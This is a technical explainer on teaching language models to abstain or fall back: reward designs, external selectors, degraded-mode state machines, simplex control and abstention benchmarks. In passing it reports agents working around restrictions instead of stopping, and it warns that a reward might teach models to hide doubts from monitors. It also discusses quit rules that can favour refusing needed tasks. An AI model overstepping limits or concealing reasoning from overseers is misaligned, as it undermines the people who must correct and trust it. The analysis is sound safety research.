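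The difference is easiest to see in a single update. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its responses to a problem, falls back on 90% and makes errors on 5%, with $c$ at 0.4. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each outcome, and a softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Under the average reward, the push on an outcome's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average is $0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.41$, so the push towards success is

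$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.41) = 0.0295$$

Under the new objective, it is

$$(1-c)(1-p_S) + c\,\frac{p_S\,p_E}{1-p_E} = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.571$$

which is about 19 times as strong. The logarithm cancels the small factor $p_S$ that weakened the first push. The table gives all three pushes and the probabilities after one update with a step size of 1.

| Outcome | Before | Push, average reward | After | Push, new objective | After |
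|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5% | +0.030 | 5.2% | +0.571 | 13.2% |
| Fallback | 90% | −0.009 | 89.9% | −0.521 | 79.7% |
| Error | 5% | −0.021 | 4.9% | −0.050 | 7.1% |

Errors also become more common under the new objective. To improve, the model has to move probability away from the fallback, and some of that probability goes to errors.

This willingness to try leads to persistent errors on problems the model cannot learn to solve. If attempts succeed with a fixed probability $q$ below $c$, the average reward is highest when the model never tries, but the new objective is highest when it tries with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 5%, the model tries 21% of the time, and 20% of all its responses are wrong. Actual error rates can be lower because the algorithm estimates the objective from a sample of responses. If none of them succeeds, the success term drops out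 and the update favours falling back.

Training can also still collapse into always choosing the safe state. In the maze with $c$ at 0.8, networks trained with 16 or 32 attempts per update learned to always go to the safe square, and only the network trained with 64 kept reaching the goal. A small sample seldom contains the rare success that the method needs to amplify.

### Mathematics and Minesweeper

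For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to end each reply with a box containing either an answer or "I don't know". Each prompt included one of five sentences that set the degree of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", and each sentence had its own value of $c$. The models learned from the outcomes of their own attempts, without labels showing which problems were too hard.

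On AIME, a difficult American school contest, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the boldest setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Nearly all the answers it stopped giving were wrong. But it can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, and therefore at most 17.8% at the most cautious. At least a third of the answers it still gave were therefore wrong, although a $c$ of 0.8 is meant to require 80% confidence.

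Some of the published replies show what the model reacts to. In a problem about coloured marbles, the model derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, wrote that this was impossible and ended with "I don't know". In another reply, it cited the "time allowed", although the prompt set no time limit. The reasons the model writes may therefore not be what caused the fallback.

In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. A four-billion-parameter model had 12 turns to clear a board of 36 squares with six mines. Clearing the board counted as a success, hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error, and surviving to the last turn counted as a fallback.

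| Training | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback ($c = 0$) | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.25$ | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.5$ | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.75$ | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, $c = 0.5$ | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the fallback reward $c$ at 0.5, the model won more often and made fewer errors. The team suspects that learning to survive leads the model to safer positions, from which it can win more easily. Without a fallback reward, errors accumulated in the later turns, when a risky move was the only remaining way to earn anything. A chatbot rewarded only for finishing tasks could start taking similar risks near the end of a long job. However, setting $c$ to 0.25 gave a slightly lower success rate than using no fallback reward.

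The team also tested the mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from many fields. At its most cautious setting, the model had an abstention F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general assistant of the same size. This score combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

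This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Software recognised the trained model's abstentions by the exact phrase "I don't know", while another language model judged the comparison model's replies. About 44.7% of the 8,220 questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 0.618 on the pooled questions. The published scores are averages over 20 datasets, so the comparison is rough, but 0.677 is probably not far above what such a program would score. More cautious prompts also produced more abstention on questions outside mathematics, which is clearer evidence of transfer.

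Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long tasks, and none of their language models exceeded four billion parameters. They also note that someone has to define a suitable fallback for each domain, such as a square in the maze or a phrase in mathematics. For the father whose paracetamol dose was inaudible, the developers would have to decide whether to reward "I don't know" as much as asking for the missing amount. If the rewards are equal, training does not favor asking.

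### A separate selector

Collapse arises because the model itself decides whether to abstain. Developers can avoid it by having the model always answer and letting a separate program, the selector, decide whether the user sees the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that this works about as well as leaving the decision to the model.

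They compare methods at equal coverage, because a model that answers less often can easily make fewer errors. At a given coverage, the number of errors that reach users is

$$\text{errors left} = \text{original errors} - \text{net corrections} - \text{errors withheld}$$

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a selector withholds 400 answers, 300 of them wrong. Users see 600 answers with 200 errors, a selective risk of 33%. If training the model to abstain also corrects 50 answers overall, and it still withholds 400 answers, 300 of them wrong, users see 150 errors and the risk falls to 25%. This improvement comes entirely from more accurate answers, since the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

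TruthRL is a training method that rewards correct answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. Across three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained wrong. A selector based on semantic entropy reached 84.6% on the original models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

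The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a selector afterwards. At the coverage of the standard TruthRL models, the average error rates among the answers were:

| Method | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Original model with semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy training, then semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, then a probe of the activations | 26.0% |

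Training therefore mattered, but training the models to abstain added little. The probe's advantage came mainly from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the probe did slightly worse than TruthRL on average. Accuracy training also often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the team had to refit the probe afterwards.

A selector is also easier to adjust, because developers can change its threshold quickly. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. GracefulRL's five prompts gave more control, but Zhang and colleagues did not include GracefulRL in the comparison.

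Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested what happens when the questions change. They trained a selector on 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. At a required confidence $t$, a right answer scored $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. The baseline was a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The table averages over required confidences of 65% and 85%.

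| | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open, confidence filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Either set, always abstaining | 0% | None | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the model answer more questions with fewer errors. It also beat the filter on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries it had not seen in training. But only 57% of the answers it let through there were right, well short of the required confidence, so withholding every answer would have scored better. Part of the loss came from strict grading, which accepted only listed answers. After the team reviewed a sample and corrected the grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from the score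 for always abstaining.

The team also trained the model itself to abstain, using 504 questions for each version. The results varied too much between runs to support or rule out this approach. One difficulty is the reverse of collapse, where the model never abstains. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, raising the required confidence lowers all their scores by the same amount. The method compares responses only with one another, so the change has no direct effect on the update. Unless the model happens to abstain, it also gets no direct evidence of how abstaining is scored.

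A middle course is to train the model to report its confidence and let software apply the threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this because a model that must always report a number cannot learn to stay silent on every input, and in their experiments it improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Arora and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared GracefulRL with a similar confidence-reporting method. GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors. However, their smaller comparison model only ever reported a confidence of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and the larger one became less accurate on AIME as its calibration improved. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the confidence training works.

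For a chatbot that only answers questions, the evidence favours accuracy training with a separate selector, since developers can inspect and adjust the trigger without retraining the model. A selector is less suited to a model that takes actions, because some actions can't be undone by withholding the last message. Doing so doesn't restore a booking the model has already cancelled, and in Minesweeper, uncovering a mine ends the game. In such tasks, the model itself has to learn when to stop taking risks.

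### Rewarding reasoning that stops in time

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found that several reasoning models detected that an unanswerable task lacked information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then kept writing (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). In a small study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

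The team designed a reward called SURE, which penalises reasoning after that point:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that another model identifies as mentioning missing information. If there is no such sentence, the penalty is zero. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains gets a reward of 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, the reward is about 0.92.

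The researchers trained three models of about four billion parameters and one of eight billion. On average, the models' abstention performance improved by 14.7%, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points.

Efficiency probably did not cause most of the improvement in abstention, although the title suggests it did. The team trained other copies of the model with a reward for correctness only, and others with a reward for correctness and a plain penalty for length. On AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, abstention rose from 69% to 77% with SURE, 84% with the length penalty and 85% with correctness alone. All three rewards gave credit for justified abstentions, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which probably explains most of the gain. SURE's advantage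 was that it shortened the reasoning without the nine-point loss of accuracy that came with the plain length penalty.

SURE may also teach a model to leave its doubts out of its reasoning when it is going to guess anyway. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if the reasoning never mentions missing information, but only 0.125 if it does so in sentence 10 of 40. Omitting these doubts would deprive a monitor of a useful signal. The published experiments don't test for this effect.

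The team also compared SURE with a version of the probe that Liu and colleagues used to stop a model's reasoning. One four-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 83.4% of unanswerable questions with SURE and 79.2% with the probe. The rate of needless abstention was 18.4% with SURE and 33.3% with the probe. The trained behaviour did better than the external trigger here, although the SURE model had much more training on such questions.

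### From hard questions to garbled ones

None of these experiments used corrupted text. The unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench lack context, have unknown answers, rest on false premises, are subjective or ambiguous, or ask about facts that have since changed. The trivia questions were intact. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest, using arithmetic problems with one quantity removed, much as the slamming door removed the father's dose. But they trained and tested on problems from the same set, so their results show that models can learn to spot such gaps but don't show that models can learn this from other kinds of difficulty.

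A learned fallback should carry over better to garbled messages that cause the same trouble as the training problems did. The expectations in the table are inferred from the experiments, since none of these studies tested its inputs.

| Message | Nearest training problem | Should the fallback appear? |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I give her [unintelligible] millilitres of paracetamol syrup?" | A problem with a quantity removed | Probably, if training included such problems |
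| "asdfghjkl" | None | Uncertain, because there is no task to attempt |
| The dog's dose, with "fifty" kilos for "fifteen" | An easy, complete problem | No, because the calculation succeeds |

A model trained on hard mathematics learns to fall back when its work goes badly, as it did when the marble problem produced an impossible fraction. Multiplying 50 by 5 mg produces no such warning, so the model may not fall back there. Even if it does, it may only say "I don't know" when it should ask the father about the amount.

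Developers could train the model directly on garbled input. They would convert clear messages to speech, add noise, run the audio through the speech recogniser, and score each reply against the original message. A reply would get a reward of 1 for answering the user's question, $c$ for falling back by asking the user to repeat the unclear part, and 0 for answering a different question. Nobody would have to label which transcripts are too damaged.

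Such training can only use information that reaches the model. Suppose 1,000 transcripts give a dog's weight as "fifty" kilos, but the owner said "fifteen" in 50 of them, and nothing else in the text separates the two groups. Answering succeeds 95% of the time, so with $c$ at 0.9, the best policy is to answer all 1,000, which gives 50 owners the wrong dose. Raising $c$ above 0.95 makes the model ask every owner to confirm the weight. Suppose the software also passes on the recogniser's confidence, which is low for 60 transcripts, including 40 of the wrong ones. Answering those 60 would succeed only a third of the time, so with $c$ still at 0.9, the best policy is to ask those owners to confirm the weight and answer the other 940. This catches 40 of the 50 errors but adds 20 unnecessary questions.

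## Entering, holding and leaving a degraded mode

A degraded mode restricts what the system can write or do until a stated condition ends it. Without one, a model that has learned to write "I don't know" may decline one message and then answer the next without accounting for the earlier problem. This matters when the later message looks fine by itself. If the father whose paracetamol dose was inaudible asks "So is that all right?", the question is clear, but the dose is still missing, and the system needs a record of that.

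Engineers describe such behaviour with a *state machine*, which lists the states a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. The table shows an example for a voice assistant that answers questions about medicines. The assistant's developers would have to set the two confidence thresholds by testing.

| State | Entered when | Permitted outputs and actions | What the user learns | Left when |
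|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | A conversation starts, or the user confirms the details | Everything the product offers | Nothing special | A number or a medicine's name is missing, or the recogniser's confidence in it is below 70% |
| **Checking** | A detail is missing or doubtful | One question that repeats what the system heard | Which part is missing | The user confirms the details (to normal), or the answer is unclear too (to degraded) |
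| **Degraded** | The clarifying question has failed | Fixed texts about doses, and normal replies on unrelated subjects | That the assistant can't check doses for now, and how to change that | Every missing detail arrives in typing or with at least 90% confidence (to checking) |
| **Handed over** | A life may be at risk, or the user accepts an offer of a pharmacist | The emergency number and the progress of the call | Who is taking over, and what that person has been told | The person closes the case, or nobody answers (to degraded) |

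A handover is complete only when somebody accepts it, because the queue may be backed up, as Waymo's was during the power cut. Until then, the fixed texts and the emergency number stay available.

### The garbled dose, message by message

The father's first message arrives without the amount, so the software switches from normal mode to checking mode. The model repeats what it received and asks for the amount, the girl's age and the strength of the syrup.

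He answers, but she is crying beside the phone, and the recogniser transcribes "nine millilitres" with 55% confidence. He may have said "five". This second failure moves the system into the degraded state, and the software sends a fixed text saying that the assistant can't check a dose from these recordings, that the carton lists doses by age and that he can type the details. The text also gives the emergency number in case she has already had too much.

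The father loses patience and says, "Just tell me, yes or no." The recogniser transcribes this with 98% confidence. A monitor that examined only the latest message would accept it, and the model might then find "nine millilitres" earlier in the conversation and give a verdict on it. The state machine stays in the degraded state because the message contains none of the missing details. The reply should still change, since repeating the same text would probably drive him away. It could offer him contact with a pharmacist and a box for typing the number.

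Sha (2008) describes a similar problem with hospital painkiller pumps in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. After major surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify in advance that the patient will press it sensibly, so the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. The assistant likewise can't rely on the father to stop asking.

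He finally types that he means 5 ml, that she is four and that the bottle contains 120 mg per 5 ml. The system moves back to checking and repeats these details in case he has mistyped one. When he confirms them, the system returns to normal and the model compares the amount with the instructions for that syrup. If he had written at any point that she had drunk the whole bottle, the system would have gone straight to handover.

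### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

The example system treats a spoken detail as suspect below 70% confidence but requires 90% before relying on one again, so that small changes in confidence don't switch it back and forth. Suppose there is no checking state and six successive messages have confidences of 68%, 72%, 69%, 74%, 67% and 93%. With a single threshold of 70%, the system would switch at every message, and it would answer the second and fourth although the recording had hardly improved. With separate thresholds, it enters the degraded state at the first message and leaves at the sixth.

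Control engineers call the rapid switching *chatter* and the gap between the thresholds *hysteresis*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes latched from unlatched designs. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the triggering condition ends, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a human decision. The father's conversation needs a latch because his demand for a yes or no would otherwise have ended the degraded mode.

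Auto GCAS, for example, takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and holds the manoeuvre until the path is clear. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers nevertheless ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

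False alarms affect more messages when each one starts a mode that persists. If 1% of messages trigger a false alarm and each alarm starts a mode that lasts five messages, nearly 5% of messages are restricted, compared with 1% if each alarm affects only one reply. For this reason, the mode in the example restricts only doses, and the father can still ask when the pharmacy closes.

### Garbled text in the history

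Returning to normal does not remove the garbled messages. Chatbot software usually sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so "nine millilitres" is still there after the father has typed 5. Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, tested two speech models that keep earlier audio and found that values in irrelevant old recordings pulled later answers towards specific wrong values, beyond the general effect of a longer history.

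A correction doesn't reliably cancel an earlier reading. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that 15 models performed 39% worse on average when researchers revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. It found that models made early assumptions, relied on them too heavily and did not recover. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found traces of the old interpretation even after the user had clarified the request, but fewer when the researchers explicitly declared the earlier state invalid. The system should therefore mark "nine millilitres" as wrong, or delete it, as well as adding the new number.

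The model's own earlier replies can also make a mistake persist. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used another model to judge 729 GPT-5.2 replies in real conversations. The judge flagged 14.3% of them for carrying over errors or habits from earlier replies. When the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem recurred in none of the retested cases. Some of the problems might have disappeared anyway, because the team regenerated only flagged replies, but it is hard to explain by chance alone why all of them did.

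Long conversation histories don't always reduce accuracy. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept all 12 key facts through at least 140 turns of distracting conversation. That test mostly required the model to retrieve facts that were correct from the start. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing task, and accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns although the questions got no harder. One wrong early answer could make every later reply consistently wrong, with no visible sign of the error. A verified summary of the current state preserved accuracy.

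In the father's case, the summary would contain the girl's age, the strength of the syrup and the confirmed 5 ml. The software could keep the original recordings for a pharmacist or an investigator without showing them to the model again.

Developers may not know which earlier message caused the trouble. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a method called Loci that begins when a user rejects a proposal. It gives each earlier interpretation $i$ a score for how likely it is to have ruled out what the user wants:

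$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\tilde{\ell}_i(x)]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows that option and 0 if it excludes it. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. If the evening flights have a combined probability of 70% after the traveller rejects a proposal, the recorded interpretation scores 0.7. Loci keeps interpretations with low scores, deletes those with high scores and asks the user about those in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it would ask the traveller about the time.

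In free-form conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges to recover than the best alternative. But it starts only when the user rejects an answer. A traveller notices a flight at the wrong time, but a father who gets a wrong dose may accept it.

### Inside the model or around it

Developers can describe the four states in the model's instructions and let the model choose which one applies. A capable model may recognise "she's had the lot" as an emergency, which a list of key phrases could miss. But the current state is then recorded only in the text of the conversation, which the software may truncate, and the user may persuade the model to leave that state. Ordinary software can instead store the state in a variable, withhold replies and block actions. It follows its rules however often the father insists, but it detects only the signs its developers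 specified.

Using both the model and the software to detect unreadable messages helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 10% of these messages. If their failures are independent, both miss the same message 1% of the time. A fault that affects both, such as a recogniser that reports high confidence in a wrong number, is called a common-cause failure. If such a fault causes half of each one's misses, both miss the same message at least 5% of the time.

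A component that may be confused should not be the only one to decide whether it is. A reasonable rule is that either the model or the software can start the degraded mode, but neither can end it without confirmed details. The fixed texts should also be stored separately from the model, since a bug like the one that made ChatGPT write nonsense in 2024 would garble a fallback the model had to write itself.

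The fallback can also have faults. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the navigation system has failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore block the manoeuvre when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

### The simplex arrangement

The *simplex architecture* is a standard way in control engineering to use a component that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple and verified controller stands by, and a switch selects which one is in control. Sha illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. The fast one may contain bugs, while the slow one is simple enough to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

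The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller runs new, complex software, and its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that engineers had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The switch therefore has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the system. Hobbs and colleagues define the set of such states as

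$$C_S = \{x : \phi(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \geq 0\}$$

where $C_A$ contains the states that break no safety rule, and $\phi(t;x)$ is the state after time $t$ if the simple controller takes over in state $x$. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, so it is in $C_A$. It isn't in $C_S$, because the brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

Applying this to language is hard, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the adaptation of such safety concepts to language models as an open question. Several things could serve as the simple controller:

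- **A fixed message** is easy to check in advance but can't adapt to the situation.
- **A form with a dose table** can handle the father's question without interpreting speech, but only because his question fits a form.
- **A smaller language model** covers more questions but is still too complex to verify, and it may share the larger model's errors.
- **A pharmacist** can deal with the unexpected, but Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify.

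The switch is at least as difficult. Checking a medical explanation can be as hard as writing one, unlike checking that a list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. Software can check narrower properties, such as whether every amount in a reply comes from the confirmed details or the dose table. It must run these checks before the reply appears, because the father may act on a number as soon as he reads it.

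The switch and the simple controller also need protection from the faults they guard against. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. A crash of the shared operating system can disable the switch and the simple controller too. If a chatbot, its monitor and its fixed messages run on one server, a single failure can stop all three.

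### MODE-RAG and SAFESHIELD

Two research systems from 2026 use parts of this arrangement. *MODE-RAG* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about videos using retrieved text. The underlying seven-billion-parameter model sometimes repeated words endlessly or leaked internal labels into its replies. A rule-based interceptor, called a "Dead Man's Switch", searches the output for such patterns. When it finds one, the system drops to a simpler state that uses only text.

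The trigger is simple and doesn't depend on the model noticing its own failure. On 1,000 test items, the whole system, which also includes several other checks, raised the average score from 4.40 to 5.45 out of 10. The best of the other methods Wei and colleagues tested scored 5.21. They give no separate figure for the interceptor. The choice of fallback is also questionable, since the retrieved texts in this test were deliberately misleading, and the fallback depends even more on any bad text the earlier filters miss.

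Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, surround a four-billion-parameter model with four decisions:

1. *Admission* decides whether a request may enter.
2. *Routing* chooses how to handle it.
3. *Evidence* determines whether the system has found documents good enough to support an answer.
4. *Release* decides whether the user sees the reply.

In one experiment, the team kept the admission check but let rejected requests continue. The system then stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although the check still recorded the same rejections. In another, the release check no longer received the retrieved documents. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mainly because the share of replies it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. A trigger therefore has to control what happens next, and a later check needs the evidence that earlier ones used.

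SAFESHIELD mainly targets harmful requests, and its handling of missing evidence would be a poor safe state. If it finds no suitable document, the model answers without one, and the system skips the check that compares the reply with the documents. It still tests whether repeated answers agree, but this misses errors that the model makes consistently. The system also has no mode that persists between requests, so it would treat the father's demand for a yes or no as a new request.

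### Agents that stop halfway

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, such as a bank's payment system. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether agents behave more safely if they can quit. The study used ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools so that mistakes have no real consequences. ToolEmu has 144 scenarios, whose instructions leave out something important, and 36 sets of tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks.

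The researchers compared ordinary instructions with two variants, one telling the agent that it could quit and one telling it that it must quit if, for example, it needed more information to act safely. Another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across 12 model configurations, permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The explicit rule raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

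| Model | Safety, ordinary → explicit rule | Helpfulness, ordinary → explicit rule | Tasks quit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Models varied widely around these averages. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety but lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while some downloadable models rarely quit. One published example shows why permission to quit may not be enough. A user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to an address in his notes, which contain two addresses. With only permission to quit, the agent notes the ambiguity but sends the money to the first address anyway, whereas with the explicit rule it stops and asks.

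The safety score also favours quitting, because it rates the risk of the actions the agent has carried out. An agent that quits before doing anything gets full marks, even if the user needed the task done. If every task that Claude 4 Sonnet quit had scored 3 and the rest had scored its usual average, its overall score would have been about 2.45. It actually scored 2.22, so it may have quit some tasks only after a risky action, or carried on with riskier tasks.

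Quitting in this study ends the task. An agent halfway through changing a hotel booking may be in a state where stopping is unsafe. A degraded mode for agents should therefore allow some actions, such as reading records, reversing a recent step and telling the user what remains undone. Developers can also choose a safer order of steps in advance, such as having the agent make the new booking before it cancels the old one.

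Existing controls often lack such a plan. According to *Soteria* (2026), monitors that check an agent's actions against written rules can block a step but offer no verified way to recover. The Soteria system plans the task and checks the plan before the agent uses any tool. This raised task success by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. If it can't verify a whole plan, it falls back on the best partly verified one and continues the task. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a more cautious supervisor for an agent that manages vehicles' electric power systems. When uncertainty is high or checks fail, the supervisor restricts the agent to monitoring, reduces the equipment's output or escalates the case.

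Agents don't reliably stop when they meet an obstacle. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. The ToolEmu results show that instructions can make quitting more common, but a restricted mode for agents also needs software that withdraws access to the tools.

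### ChatGPT's under-18 mode

ChatGPT already has a persistent mode triggered by uncertainty. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate whether users are under 18 and give them the under-18 version when it wasn't confident. This mode meets most of the five-part specification. The hazard is that a minor receives unsuitable content, and the trigger is doubt about the user's age. The behaviour includes blocking graphic sexual content, and adults can leave the mode by proving their age.

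The transition is the least clear part. Changing the rules between conversations is simple, but a change in the middle of one could leave an adult with a half-finished story and no explanation. False alarms also have an unusual drawback, because an adult has to hand over personal information to correct one.

The exit condition requires evidence of age beyond the user's word, so it is stricter than any condition a model could check from the conversation alone. It resembles the father's confirmed details in that respect. But the trigger depends on who is writing, so a garbled question about paracetamol from a verified adult would not activate it.

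## How reliably present models fall back

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, provide the best evidence of how often a system enters a degraded mode when it should, since a specification for the mode doesn't show this. Some benchmarks measure how often models decline questions they can't answer correctly.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench in 2025 from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, and tested 20 models on it. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

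Abstention recall varied widely with the kind of question, from nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows to close to zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often invented details missing from the question and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

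The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, which are now old. Later work suggests that the penalty isn't inevitable. Tsvilodub and colleagues got reasoning models to abstain more often on the same benchmark by rewarding justified abstentions.

AbstentionBench is also too coarse to show that a fallback is highly reliable. A small language model classifies each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudges 12% of abstentions, a model that abstains on every unanswerable question will score only 88%. The benchmark also counts replies that express uncertainty or add caveats as abstentions, so "I don't know" scores the same as a well-chosen question about the missing dose.

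### How often current models guess

For newer models, the most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. It asks 3,000 questions once each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

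$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines 300, its rate is 100/400, or 25%. The rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Lucky guesses count as right answers, so they don't affect the numerator.

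Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. In the October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate ranged from 4% to 50% for the three models below. The shares of wrong answers, the selective risk and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published figures.

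| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Opus gave more right answers than Argon and about eight times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the two losses in Chow's rule. If the loss is 100 for a wrong answer and 10 for declining, the average loss per question is about 7 for Argon and 19 for Opus, counting partial answers as declined. If the loss for declining is 60, the averages are about 32 for Argon and 28 for Opus. The averages are equal when the loss for declining is about 47. A user with no other source of help might do better with Opus, while a father with a medicine carton in the kitchen would do better with Argon.

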